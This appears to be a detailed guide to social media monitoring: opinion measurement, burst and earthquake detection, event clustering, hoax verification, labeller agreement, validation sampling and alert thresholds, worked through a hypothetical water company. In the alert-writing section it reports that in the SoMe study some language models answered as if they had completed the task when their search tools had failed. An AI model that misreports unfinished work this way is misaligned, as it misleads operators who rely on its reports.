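Comparing overall results from posts and polls cannot show why they disagree, because the posters and the poll respondents may be different people. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by comparing tweets and survey answers from the same people. Americans who took part in a regular survey during the pandemic could volunteer their Twitter names. The researchers read 1,372 tweets about Trump, masks, lockdowns and vaccines by 1,129 of these participants, judged each person's stance, and compared it with that person's survey answers. Because people judged the tweets, classifier error could not explain the mismatches.

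The survey classed 44 percent of respondents as neutral on vaccines, 43 percent as in favour and 14 percent as against, but the readers hardly ever confidently judged a tweet's author to be neutral. If only people with firm views posted, in proportion to their numbers, a perfect stance classifier would report about 75 percent in favour. The survey's neutral share was so much higher partly because the researchers counted people "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated as neutral.

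The readers were also sometimes wrong about people who did take a side. Excluding neutral answers, about 30 percent of those whose tweets seemed to favour vaccines or masks had given the opposite answer in the survey. About a quarter of those who seemed to oppose Trump had said in the survey that they supported him. The mismatch would probably be smaller among ordinary users, because the researchers chose similar numbers of people from each side, whereas far more people in the survey favoured masks and vaccines than opposed them.

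Some people had changed their minds between the survey and the tweet, especially about vaccines. This explains only some of the mismatches, because people who took the survey twice gave the same answers far more often than their tweets matched their answers, even over similar gaps in time. In nearly all the mismatches, the person looked more liberal on Twitter than in the survey. Joseph and colleagues suggest that Twitter's left-leaning users may affect what others are willing to say there.

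### Using posts as a separate signal

Joseph and colleagues conclude that surveys and posts measure different things and work best together. A survey asks all respondents the same question, including those who have never thought about it, while people who post choose their subject, timing and audience. Conrad and colleagues cite a Twitter user who reported posting nothing they would not want their mother, employer or professor to see. Weighting posts by age or region cannot supply the opinions of people who did not post about the subject.

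Posts are most useful when people write about things they know first-hand. *Using Social Media To Predict the Future* (Phillips, Dowling and colleagues, 2017), a review of forecasting studies that used social media, describes two attempts to make predictions about football. One team of researchers could predict from posts when a match would take place, to within eight hours and up to six days ahead, because fans post about their plans. Another team tried to predict the winners of early matches at the 2014 World Cup and did no better than chance, because fans don't know who will win. Similarly, customers' posts are better evidence of what colour their water is than of whether the whole city would accept a higher bill, and the customers who don't mind paying more are unlikely to post about it.

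The water company can use posts to find out which faults people are complaining about, in what words and in which streets, and compare each month with earlier ones. It should label its charts "share of posts", not "share of customers". To estimate the share of customers, it has to survey a random sample of them, which it can do once or twice a year and compare with the corrected figures from the posts. If negative posts double while the survey shows no change in satisfaction, both results may be correct, because the same unhappy customers may be posting more. Staff can check this in a few minutes by counting how many different accounts wrote the posts.

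## Detecting events and confirming that they are real

An event here is something that happens at a particular time and place and that people post about, such as a burst main, an earthquake or a concert. A monthly chart of opinion is too slow to catch a fault while it is happening. To do that, a monitoring tool has to spot a change in posts within minutes, work out roughly what happened and where, and pass it to someone who can check it.

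### Testing for a burst

Most tools begin by counting. They split the day into short windows, count the matching posts in each, and look for a burst, meaning a rise above the number expected for that time. Suppose posts containing "no water" average 4 every ten minutes in one city. Some windows will contain 2 and others 7 when nothing is wrong, so the tool needs a rule for how far ordinary counts stray from the average. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens in a fixed period if the occurrences are independent of each other and the average rate is steady. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k posts is

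P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to k.

With an average of 4 posts per ten-minute window, the probability of 11 or more is 0.28 percent, or about one window in 350. A day has 144 such windows, so a tool that watches 500 terms, such as "no pressure", "brown water" and street names, runs the test 72,000 times a day. If all the terms behave like "no water", alerting at 11 posts produces about 200 false alarms a day, while alerting at 15 produces about 1.4.

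The higher threshold misses small events. The table shows how likely the tool is to send an alert in the first ten minutes of a fault, depending on how many posts the fault adds to the usual 4.

| Posts the fault adds in ten minutes | Alert at 11 posts | Alert at 15 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 2% |
| 8 | 65% | 23% |
| 16 | 99% | 90% |

A fault that cuts off a single street might add only 4 posts, and a tool set at 15 would hardly ever report it.

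Counting posts over 20 minutes catches some of these events. The tool then runs 36,000 tests a day, the usual count is 8, and alerting at 22 posts gives about 1.2 false alarms a day. A fault that adds 8 posts every ten minutes raises the expected count to 24, and the tool detects it 69 percent of the time. Two ten-minute windows with a threshold of 15 cover the same period but detect the fault only 40 percent of the time. With the longer window, though, staff may hear about a large fault ten minutes later. Some operators run both tests, using a short window with a high threshold for big events and a long window for small ones, and accept the false alarms from each.

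These figures depend on a steady average, which real posts don't have. Suppose each of the 500 terms, like "no water", averages 6 posts per window for half the day and 2 for the other half. The overall average is still 4, but the threshold of 15 gives about 50 false alarms a day instead of 1.4, nearly all of them in the busy half. A tool should compare the count at six o'clock on a Tuesday evening with counts from earlier Tuesdays at six. Posts are not independent either, because one angry post can bring forty replies. Counting each account once per window removes some of this effect, although people who read the same post may still start writing about it at the same time.

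### Earthquakes, the favourable case

Event detection from social media first proved successful with earthquakes. After the May 2008 earthquake in Wenchuan, China, people online pointed out that first-hand accounts had appeared on Twitter before the notice from the US Geological Survey (USGS), the agency that reports earthquakes worldwide (Earle, Guy and colleagues, 2010, *OMG Earthquake! Can Twitter Improve Earthquake Response?*). The agency had gaps in its network of seismographs, the instruments that record shaking, so it tested whether it could detect earthquakes from tweets alone.

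Earle, Bowden and Guy (2011), in *Twitter earthquake detection*, collected tweets from August to November 2009 that contained "earthquake" or one of four equivalents, such as the Spanish "terremoto" and the Indonesian "gempa". They removed every tweet with a link, a repost mark or another user's name, because those tweets were likely to come from people discussing the news and not from people who had just felt the ground move. Then they borrowed a formula that seismologists use to pick out a tremor from background vibration:

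C = STA / (m × LTA + b)

STA is the number of tweets in the last minute, and LTA is the average number per minute over the hour before that. The detector sends an alert when C rises above 1 and cannot send another until C has fallen to 0.25, which prevents repeated alerts for one earthquake. The constants m and b control its sensitivity. The threshold rises when people are already tweeting about earthquakes. With m = 4 and b = 10, the detector sends an alert only above 10 tweets a minute after an hour with none, but only above 30 after an hour that averaged 5 a minute.

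| Setting | Confirmed earthquakes | Possible earthquakes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (m = 2, b = 5) | 61 | 10 | 75 |
| Moderate (m = 4, b = 10) | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Conservative (m = 19, b = 9) | 18 | 1 | 0 |

The detector's sensitive setting found 13 more earthquakes than its moderate setting but raised 73 more false alarms. At the moderate setting, the detector caught about three quarters of the earthquakes within two minutes. The USGS catalogue lists 5,175 earthquakes for the same period, but the detector finds only those that many people feel, which are also the ones emergency services most need to know about.

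Both false alarms at the moderate setting came from real bursts of tweets containing the right word. One followed an earthquake drill in California, and the other a space shuttle landing, when people wrote that the loud noise had been a sonic boom and not an earthquake. Anyone reading the tweets would have seen immediately that there had been no earthquake. The detector also missed the Samoa earthquake of September 2009, whose tsunami killed more than 180 people. The team had collected no immediate tweets from Samoa, and tweets about the news built up too gradually to trigger an alert, so an operator relying on the detector alone would not have been alerted. Earle and colleagues considered this correct behaviour, because they wanted the detector to find earthquakes that nobody had yet announced.

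The researchers acknowledged that they had chosen the detector's settings by trying many combinations on the same tweets they used for the test, so the results make it look more accurate than it is. The USGS later ran a version live for more than two years. It found two or three felt earthquakes a day, most of them within 20 to 120 seconds. Of its detections, 9 percent were false, compared with 2 of 53 (about 4 percent) in the original test.

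In Japan, Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo (2010), in *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users*, added a classifier. "Earthquake!" and "Now it is shaking" are reports, but other tweets with the same words describe an earthquake conference, somebody shaking hands, or yesterday's tremor. Their program learned to separate these from labelled examples, using the words in a tweet, the words next to "earthquake" or "shaking", and the length of the tweet. They then treated each person as an unreliable sensor. About 35 percent of the reports that the classifier accepted were false, so one report was weak evidence. If reports are independent, however, the probability that five are all false is

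0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.005

or half a percent. The system detected 96 percent of earthquakes that reached 3 or more on the Japanese scale of shaking, and it emailed its users well before the official announcement went out on air. An earthquake's waves travel at 3 to 7 kilometres a second, so someone 100 kilometres away has about 20 seconds before they arrive, and a fast enough email could get there first.

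Few events suit the method as well as earthquakes. Everyone in the area feels an earthquake at the same moment, and people describe it with one or two words that they seldom use otherwise. Seismographs show within minutes whether the detector was right, and Japan has enough earthquakes to test it repeatedly. Sakaki and colleagues pointed out that Japan was the one region where frequent earthquakes and large numbers of Twitter users clearly coincided. A burst water main has none of these advantages. People discover that their water is off when they next turn on a tap, which may be hours later, so a main that bursts at three in the morning may not produce a single post. When people do post, they describe the problem in dozens of ways.

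### Grouping posts into events

Counting works only for words that someone has chosen to track. To detect unexpected events, a tool can use first story detection, which compares each new post with earlier ones and picks out any that resembles none of them. A simple measure of similarity divides the number of words two posts share by the square root of the product of their word counts. "No water on Elm Street" and "Elm Street has no water" have five words each and share four, so their similarity is 4 / √(5 × 5) = 0.8. "Loud bang by the reservoir" shares no words with either and scores 0, so the tool would treat it as the start of a new event.

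"Great coffee on Elm Street" would have a similarity score of 0.6 with the first post, so a tool with a cut-off of 0.5 would group it with the posts about the outage. Better systems therefore give rare words more weight than common ones, or compare the lists of numbers that a transformer produces for the posts, so that two posts about a dry tap score as similar even if one uses the word "tap" and the other "faucet".

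Comparing every new post with millions of old ones takes too long. In 2010 Saša Petrović, Miles Osborne and Victor Lavrenko published a faster method, which sorts similar posts into the same bucket and compares each new post only with the few in its bucket. They ran it on 160 million tweets. Most posts that are unlike any earlier one are trivial, such as a description of someone's lunch. The researchers therefore looked at what followed each new post, and found that the number of people who joined in was a better sign of a real event than the number of posts they wrote.

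Another approach groups phrases instead of posts. Bide, Dhage and colleagues (2026), in *Cross Event Detection and Topic Evolution Mining in cross events*, split tweets into phrases, using Wikipedia article titles as a guide, and kept the unusually frequent ones. A phrase that normally appears in 4 of every 2,000 posts has an expected count of 4 and a standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, of about 2. Its score is close to 0 if it appears in fewer than 6 of 2,000 posts (the average plus one standard deviation) and close to 1 if it appears in more. As printed, though, their formula takes the normal rate from the same window it is testing, so the expected count always equals the actual count. A working version needs the rate from an earlier period.

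The program then links two phrases if each is among the other's closest matches, judging by when they appear and what the surrounding tweets say. Each set of linked phrases becomes a candidate event. "Elm Street" and "no water" would end up in the same set if both became more common in the same hour and often appeared in the same posts. The program also gives extra weight to phrases from accounts with many followers and discards candidates whose phrases rarely appear as links on Wikipedia. A water company should be careful with these two rules, because they help to find national news but would tend to filter out a burst main on Elm Street.

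The words people use also change as an event goes on. During a water outage, they might write "no water" on the first morning, "tanker at the school" by the afternoon, and "still waiting for my refund" a week later. A tool that compares new posts only with the first ones will miss the later posts or report three separate events. *Effective and Unsupervised Social Event Detection and Evolution* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that avoids this by keeping a written record of each event. The program merges near-identical posts into groups and picks a few posts to represent each group. It then looks up the most similar events in the record and asks a language model which of them the group belongs to. If the model answers "Others", the program asks it to write a name and keywords for a new event. Once enough posts have been added to an event, the model rewrites the keywords,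 so "tanker" can be added to the outage's keywords before anyone mentions a refund.

The program starts a new record every day and connects it to the previous day's. It builds a network in which two events are linked if they share a keyword, then divides the network into clusters using structural entropy, a measure of how much information it takes to describe a network. It adds the previous day's events to each new network but doesn't let them merge with each other. If an event attracts nothing new that day, the program drops it and treats it as over.

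### Working out where it is and writing the alert

Few posts carry coordinates, so a detector usually has to infer the location. *A Social Data-Driven System for Identifying Estate-related Events and Topics* (Mu, Li and Lim, 2025) describes a system from Singapore that filters posts for problems on housing estates, sorts them by type, and uses a transformer to infer the location of untagged posts down to a particular building or landmark. The USGS team took locations from people's profiles, which placed anyone on holiday in the wrong city.

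Earle and colleagues reasoned that such errors point in all directions and that averaging reduces them. That works with hundreds of posts but can fail badly with ten. Suppose ten people in one district report a dry tap, but one of them has a profile that still says Madrid, 1,200 kilometres away. The average location is then 120 kilometres outside the city, while the median, which takes the middle value of the latitudes and of the longitudes, stays in the district.

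Sakaki and colleagues used a particle filter, a method that scatters many guesses about an event's location across the map. Each new post makes nearby guesses more likely and distant ones less likely, and the program redraws the guesses to match, so they gather around the centre of the event. The method estimated the centres of earthquakes and the paths of typhoons better than the others they tried. Any such estimate is still biased towards places where many people live and post, so an outage that covers a business park and a student district will look like an outage in the student district.

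A language model can then summarize the cluster so that a person can read it in a few seconds. Its instructions should ask for the time of the first post, the likely place, the number of different accounts, how many of them claim to have seen the problem themselves, and a link to the posts behind each statement. A good alert might read, "Possible loss of supply around Elm Street since about 7:40. 14 accounts, 11 first-hand, 3 with photos. Unconfirmed." Without such instructions, the model may well write "Water main bursts on Elm Street" when no post mentions a main.

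Models can also invent an event if another part of the system fails. In *SoMe*, Xue, Cui and colleagues (2025) made the search tools return errors during event detection. DeepSeek-V3 responded as if it had finished the task in 13 percent of cases, and Kimi K2 did so in 7 percent. If a search fails, the program that calls the model should stop and report the failure instead of asking the model for a summary.

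### What benchmark scores leave out

SoMe also tested how well 13 language models find events when given working tools to search, group and summarise posts. Its 568 questions included one about what had happened in Beijing between seven and eight one morning. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 54.9 out of 100, GPT-4o scored 47.6, and the weakest model scored 3.4. Models available in late 2026 are much more capable and would probably score higher.

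A tool could score higher on this test and still raise many false alarms. Xue and colleagues started with 720 questions, one for each of 240 one-hour periods in three places, but deleted about 150 because nothing had happened in those hours, most of them late at night. The test therefore would not penalize a tool for reporting nonexistent fires during those hours, but a fire service that kept receiving such alerts would soon stop reading them.

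*Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms* (Shala, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) tests a detection system on calm discussions as well as firestorms, though firestorms are overrepresented. An online firestorm is a sudden wave of outrage against a company or person. In this system, GPT-4o mini reads a Reddit discussion every five comments and estimates the share of negative comments, how far people are egging each other on, and how many are doing it. The system sends a warning when all three estimates pass set limits and the model judges that a firestorm is at least emerging. On 60 firestorms and 60 calm discussions not used to set those limits, it caught 59 firestorms, after an average of 8.6 comments, and wrongly flagged 13 calm discussions (22 percent).

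Far fewer than half of all discussions become firestorms. If 10 of every 1,000 discussions that a company watches do, a system with these error rates catches about 10 and raises about 215 false alarms, so roughly one warning in 23 is right. The false alarm rate might also be higher in practice. Of the 100 calm discussions in the collection, 85 came from science forums, where people write long, polite answers, and none of the firestorms did. A system could do well on such data partly by telling a science forum from a political one, but a company would need it to tell ordinary complaints from the start of a firestorm on the same forum. One person labelled all the discussions, so there is no measure of how often people would disagree about the labels.

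Shala and colleagues also tested their system on completed discussions. It detected 88 of 100 firestorms and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 calm discussions. Waiting until a discussion ended removed most of the false alarms, but it would also leave a company unable to respond while the firestorm was happening.

Liu and colleagues tested their program on 68,841 English tweets from 2012 about 503 events and 64,516 French tweets from 2018 about 257 events. They scored it with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on whether pairs of posts that belong together end up in the same group. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On 21 daily blocks of English tweets, the program scored between 0.26 and 0.97 and beat the earlier methods on most days. Results in French were weaker, and an older method did better on some days, which the researchers attributed to the language model's limited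 French. The program's record of events affected the score far more than which language model it used. On one English block, removing the record lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.57, while switching to GPT-4o changed it by only 0.01.

Every tweet in both collections belonged to a labelled event. The English tweets came from a collection of about 120 million, so the program only had to sort the roughly one in 1,700 that people had already picked out. In live use it would also have to filter out the rest. Language models' training data may also include the events of 2012, which would make those events easier to name than new ones. Because the program processed the tweets in daily blocks, the scores don't measure how soon it could raise an alarm.

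Scores can also understate a model's accuracy by counting correct answers as wrong. *Multimodal Event Detection* (Dey, Bothera and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sorting disaster tweets with pictures into categories such as flood, fire and damaged buildings. A pair of networks trained on about 4,000 labelled tweets, one for text and one for images, reached an F1 score of 0.95. GPT-4o, given the text, the picture and five examples, reached 0.64. Part of the gap arose because GPT-4o sometimes wrote that the input contained no events when the expected answer was "Non-Damage". Those answers were correct but were counted as wrong. GPT-4o also made real mistakes, such as labelling a photo from an earthquake as a flood because the picture showed a river.

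Planned events are easier to detect because organisers announce them. In the Hong Kong study of concerts and fireworks, Wang and colleagues found that a language model's choice of relevant posts matched their own about 90 percent of the time on a sample of events. They then used the popularity of those posts to predict how many visitors would arrive from mainland China the next day. Without any information on events, their model explained 80.4 percent of the daily variation in arrivals. Adding the number of events of each type raised this to 83.9 percent, and adding the popularity of the posts instead raised it to 85.7 percent. About two thirds of the gain could therefore be had from event counts alone, which a calendar could supply.

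A calendar of planned events also prevents false alarms. *Beyond Trending Topics* (2011) gives the example of Apple's developer conference, which people tweeted about before it began. If the water company has told 2,000 homes that it will shut off their supply on Thursday morning, its tool should raise the alert threshold for those streets that day, or staff will spend the morning investigating a shutoff the company planned.

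### Confirming an alert

If the alert about Elm Street arrives, with 14 accounts reporting no water, the person on duty should first find out how many of them are independent witnesses. The calculation by Sakaki and colleagues, in which five reports left only a 0.5 percent chance of error, works only if each person noticed the problem separately. If four of the five were repeating the first, the chance of error is still 35 percent. Witnesses usually describe different details, such as a dry kitchen tap, a neighbour with the same problem, or water running down the road. People who repeat a claim tend to use its wording and its photo. The person on duty can also ask a witness, for example, whether the cold tap and the toilet have both stopped.

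A lack of posts can also suggest that a reported event never happened, because a large event in a busy place produces many witnesses. If an explosion would normally bring 10 first-hand posts in ten minutes, the probability of seeing none is e^(−10), or about 0.005 percent. If a dry street would bring only 2 posts, the probability of seeing none is e^(−2), or 14 percent, so a lack of posts doesn't settle the question. According to Twitter, when USGS instruments report an earthquake in a populated area but no tweets come from there, the agency treats the report as a probable false alarm.

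On 22 May 2023, a picture that seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. One of the accounts that shared it had a paid verification mark and posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 share index briefly fell about 0.3 percent. The local fire department then announced that there had been no explosion. Nick Waters of Bellingcat pointed out that the fence in the picture blended into the crowd barriers, a common fault in AI-generated images at the time, and that nobody had posted other pictures, videos or first-hand accounts, although thousands of people work in the building. Image generators have since improved and seldom make such obvious mistakes, but someone faking an explosion would still have to fake the witness accounts too.

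Official accounts can also be wrong. On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), one of the world's largest news agencies, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The account was genuine, so a tool that gave extra weight to trusted accounts would have ranked the post at the top. Some trading programs react to headlines without waiting for a person, and the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion within minutes. It recovered almost as fast once AP staff and the White House said the report was false. Reporters from many other organisations work inside the White House, and none had mentioned an explosion. Confirmation from a second official source should therefore come through a different channel, such as a phone call to a number the operator already had.

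For physical events, the best second source is often a sensor. A water company can check the pressure in the pipes that serve Elm Street. If the company alerts at 11 posts, it gets about 200 false alarms a day. If the pressure in a given district dips for harmless reasons in 1 percent of ten-minute windows, and those dips don't themselves make people post, only about 2 of the 200 will coincide with a dip. The company could treat any alert that coincides with a dip as urgent. It shouldn't delete the others, because a blocked pipe between the main and a block of flats can cut off the residents without affecting the sensor.

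Posts can also supplement sensors that are slow or incomplete. When the Tohoku earthquake struck Japan in 2011, seismographs gave the USGS its location within 3.8 minutes but not its magnitude. According to Live Science, tweets from across Honshu persuaded the agency to call in more staff before it had that figure. In Chile, "temblor" means an ordinary tremor and "terremoto" a severe one. Use of "terremoto" jumped during the magnitude 8.2 earthquake of 2014, an early sign of its severity.

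Staff can check a picture with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies and exposes the most common trick, posting a real photo of an old disaster as if it were new. They can also compare buildings, signs and road markings with street-level maps, and the light and weather with conditions at the time. Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed record of how a picture was made, but platforms often remove it, so a missing record doesn't prove that a picture is fake. The simplest test is to ask the person who posted the picture for another taken from a different angle. Even a genuine photo may not show the cause, as with the river that GPT-4o mistook for a flood.

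Late on 3 December 2025 a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in the north of England. A picture then appeared online that seemed to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, which carries the railway through Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, learned of it at about half past midnight and stopped trains while staff inspected the bridge. They found nothing wrong, and the line was fully open again by about two in the morning. The hoax delayed 32 trains. A BBC journalist put the picture through an AI chatbot, which pointed to places where someone might have altered it. The earthquake was real, and hundreds of posts could have confirmed it, but an operator would still have needed to confirm the damage to the bridge separately.

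Network Rail was probably right to stop trains before it knew whether the bridge was damaged, because a delay of an hour and a half does far less harm than sending a train onto a broken bridge. An operator can make the same comparison for each possible response. If an engineer's visit costs $200, and finding a burst main hours earlier saves $5,000, the visit is worthwhile when the alert has more than a 4 percent chance of being true. Suppose the city has one real outage a day, large enough that the threshold of 15 catches it nine times in ten. With 1.4 false alarms a day, about 39 percent of alerts are real, and the company should send the engineer without waiting. With the threshold of 11, only about one alert in 200 is real, and someone should check the pressure readings first, which costs almost nothing.

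A public warning needs much stronger evidence, because the company can't quietly take it back. If it tells 100,000 people to boil their water based on 14 posts and is wrong, some of them will ignore the next warning. It should wait for an engineer's report, a confirmed loss of pressure or a failed water test before warning the public. In the meantime, it can tell the people on Elm Street that it has seen their posts and is investigating.

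## Testing a monitoring tool before relying on it

The water company needs to know how often its tool is wrong before it can correct its percentages and set sensible alerts. To find out, it has to compare the tool's labels with people's labels on the posts it monitors. Many users skip this step. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label text for social science. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, and 48 of those 85 ignored the need to check the labels.

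### Agreeing on the categories

Staff should define each category before they look at the tool's output. The label "negative post about our service" is too vague to show whether "Water's back, only took them nine hours" or "$80 a month for THIS?" belongs in it. The definition should settle such cases. For example, it might include sarcasm, complaints about bills, and posts that both praise and complain, but exclude news reports.

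Two people then label the same 200 posts without seeing each other's answers or the tool's. The three people who checked GPT-5's labels for *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* worked in this way. People who see the tool's answer first tend to accept it, which makes the tool look better than it is. A random 200 posts would contain only about 20 negative ones, so staff should take half of them from the posts the tool flagged. Suppose Anna and Ben label the set like this:

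| | Ben: negative | Ben: not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: negative | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Anna: not negative | 6 | 136 | 142 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

They agree on 176 posts, or 88 percent. Anna calls 29 percent of the posts negative and Ben 23 percent, so if they labelled at random at those rates, they would agree on

0.29 × 0.23 + 0.71 × 0.77 = 0.61

of them. Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two people, is therefore (0.88 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.69. With three or more labellers, researchers use a related measure called Fleiss' kappa.

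Jung, Salminen and Jansen (2022), in *Engineers, Aware! Commercial Tools Disagree on Social Media Sentiment*, quote a common scale for kappa on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". They call their own result of 0.48 "fair", the label for the band below, so a buyer should ask for the number rather than the label. If Anna and Ben had each called only 10 percent of the posts negative, the same 88 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.33, because more agreement would be expected by chance.

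The staff can learn more from the table than from kappa. Anna labelled 18 posts negative that Ben did not, while Ben labelled only 6 negative that Anna did not, so she is probably interpreting "negative" more broadly. If most of the 18 are about bills, the definition needs a sentence covering them. The staff should revise it, label 200 new posts and have a third person settle any remaining disagreements. Even careful people may find it hard to agree on labels. For *A Battle of Opinions* (2025), six people labelled 100 tweets about safety in part of Khayelitsha, a South African township, and struggled to agree.

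If people largely agree on the labels, the category is clear enough to test, but the tool may still get it wrong. Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well people agreed on a labelling task and how often a language model's labels for it led to false conclusions.

### Drawing the validation sample

Random sampling works well for common categories and badly for rare ones. A random 400 of the calm month's 6,000 posts will include only about 40 negative ones, and a tool with a true recall of 80 percent will have caught about 32 of those. It could easily be 27 or 37 by luck. The usual margin of error is

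1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) = 0.12

or 12 points either way, so the staff could not tell a tool that finds 70 percent of complaints from one that finds 90.

An alternative is to sample the flagged and unflagged posts separately. The tool flagged 1,020 posts and left 4,980. Staff label 200 from each group and find 94 negative posts among the flagged ones and 5 among the others. They then scale both results up:

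flagged posts that are negative: 1,020 × 94/200 = 479

unflagged posts that are negative: 4,980 × 5/200 = 125

recall = 479 / (479 + 125) = 79 percent

The scaling is essential because pooling the 400 labels without it would give a misleading recall of 95 percent (94 of the 99 negative posts caught).

This method measures precision well, at 47 percent, give or take 7 points. The recall estimate is as uncertain as before because it rests on five posts, each of which stands for about 25 complaints that the tool missed. If staff had found 2 negative posts among the unflagged ones instead of 5, estimated recall would be 91 percent, and if they had found 10, it would be 66 percent. Even finding none would not prove that the tool misses nothing. As a rule of thumb, if a sample contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the sample size. Here that is 1.5 percent,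 which would mean 75 missed complaints and a recall of 87 percent.

Many classifiers also give each post a score, which helps staff decide where to look for missed complaints. Suppose 600 of the unflagged posts scored just below the cut-off, and they include 90 of the 120 complaints the tool missed. The table compares four ways of using 400 labels.

| Posts that staff label | Margin of error, precision | Margin of error, recall |
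|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | 12 points | 12 points |
| 200 flagged, 200 unflagged | 7 points | 14 points |
| 100 flagged, 300 unflagged | 10 points | 12 points |
| 100 flagged, 150 just below the cut-off, 150 other unflagged | 10 points | 10 points |

Labelling 400 posts doesn't measure recall very well, however the posts are chosen. To measure it to within 5 percentage points, staff need about 250 negative posts, which means labelling about 2,500 random posts. That takes about seven hours of work. When Grizāne and colleagues reviewed Brandwatch, its customers typically spent between €35,000 and €90,000 a year on it, so a day of labelling adds little to the cost.

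The sample should include posts that are hard to label. In *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026), a study of comments about a translation feature on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, two language models labelled every comment. Their labels matched people's very closely (kappa 0.81), but that figure covers only the 67 percent of comments to which both models gave the same label. The sample used to check GPT-5 also avoided hard posts, because it was half positive and half negative, with no neutral category. Staff should also test the tool on posts they did not use to improve its instructions. Otherwise, they will be measuring how well the instructions fit posts they have already seen.

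### Errors in smaller groups

A sample big enough for the whole city can be too small for one group within it. Suppose 300 of the 6,000 posts (5 percent) are in Spanish and about 30 of those are negative. A random sample of 400 posts would include about two of the negative Spanish ones. The company would have to label all 300 Spanish posts, and its estimate of recall would still be uncertain by 14 points. It may need to collect several months of posts before it can say anything useful about its Spanish-speaking customers.

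Small samples can also show differences between districts that aren't real. If the tool catches 17 of 20 complaints from one district and 12 of 20 from another, the 25-point difference may be due to chance. With 100 complaints from each district, the same difference would almost certainly be real. The false positive rate should also be checked in each district. Distinguishing a rate of 10 percent from one of 15 percent takes about 600 posts without complaints from each district, but such posts are easy to find.

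### Choosing the threshold

The operator usually chooses how high a post must score before the tool flags it. A low threshold catches more complaints and wastes more of the staff's time. If the scores were true probabilities, the best threshold would depend only on what each kind of error costs:

threshold = cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

Suppose a wrongly flagged post costs $1 in reading time and a missed complaint costs $5, because the customer gets angrier and phones. The tool should then flag any post with more than a one in six chance of being a complaint.

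Scores are often poor guides to probability, as Li and colleagues found with most of the language models they tested. It is safer to try several thresholds on the labelled sample and add up the costs. Suppose the water company tries three and scales the results to the calm month's 6,000 posts:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Complaints missed | False flags | Cost if a miss costs $2 | Cost if it costs $5 | Cost if it costs $20 |
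|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 3% | 240 | 162 | $642 | $1,362 | $4,962 |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 120 | 540 | $780 | $1,140 | $2,940 |
| Low | 92% | 25% | 48 | 1,350 | $1,446 | $1,590 | $2,310 |

Managers can only estimate what a missed complaint costs, but a rough estimate is enough to choose a threshold. The high threshold is cheapest if a miss costs less than about $3, the low one if it costs more than about $11, and the medium one in between. Most managers can say which range fits a complaint about a bill and which fits a report of illness, and the company can set a different threshold for each.

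The best threshold also depends on the number of complaints. If 2,000 of the 6,000 posts are negative and a miss still costs $2, the medium threshold becomes the cheaper one, at $1,200 compared with $1,720 for the high one. A company that set its threshold in a quiet month should have a lower one ready for an emergency.

### Testing again

A tool's error rates can change after the test, even if the customer changes nothing. In November 2020, Ermakova, Fabian and colleagues ran 13,519 tweets about American airlines through six sentiment analysis services that companies can build into their own software. Twenty months later, they ran the same tweets through two of the services again. Google's accuracy had fallen from 73.4 to 68.9 percent, while MeaningCloud's had risen slightly, from 52.6 to 53.3 percent (*A Comparison of Commercial Sentiment Analysis Services*, 2023).

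Google's service was now labelling many negative tweets neutral, and its recall on negative tweets fell from 77 to 68 percent. The published figures imply that the share of tweets it labelled negative dropped by about eight points. An airline tracking that share would have seen an apparent improvement in customer sentiment, although the tweets were the same as before.

An upgrade can cause the same trouble even when it makes the tool better. In *Large Language Models' Accuracy in Emulating Human Experts' Evaluation of Public Sentiments* (2025), GPT-3.5 matched people's labels on 61 percent of Facebook posts about heated tobacco, while the newer GPT-4 Turbo reached about 80 percent. A company whose vendor made that switch would get better labels, but its totals would be wrong if it kept correcting them with the old error rates.

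The water company can guard against this with two sets of posts. The first is a fixed set of a few hundred labelled posts that it runs through the tool every month. If many of the tool's labels change, the vendor has changed something. Language models vary a little from run to run, so staff should run the set twice on the first day to see how many changes are normal. The second is a fresh sample that staff label every few months and after any big change, such as a new mascot or billing system. If the tool does worse on the fresh posts but the same on the fixed ones, customers have changed what they write about or how they write.

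### What vendors publish about accuracy

Most vendors that publish an accuracy figure give one number. Talkwalker advertises a sentiment tool "with 90% accuracy" and elsewhere offers custom models that reach up to 99.5 percent after 30 minutes. Mentionlytics describes early results of up to 99 percent and says its tool works in almost all languages. According to Brandwatch's *Sentiment in Engage*, the company's product for managing comments identifies sentiment "with up to 75% confidence in over 40 languages". An older Brandwatch help page is more useful because it estimates accuracy at 60 to 75 percent for most queries and notes that two people agree on the sentiment of only about 80 percent of tweets.

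The buyer can't conclude from these numbers that Talkwalker's tool is better than Brandwatch's, because the vendors didn't measure them on the same posts and "up to" gives only the best result. An average can also hide poor accuracy in some languages. A tool that is right on 95 percent of English posts and 70 percent of all others will average 90 percent if four fifths of the test posts are in English. Talkwalker offers sentiment analysis in 192 languages, so a customer who needs only Welsh should ask for the figure for Welsh. Brandwatch (2022) announced a new model with around 18 percent better accuracy. An 18 percent improvement on 60 percent accuracy gives about 71 percent, not 78.

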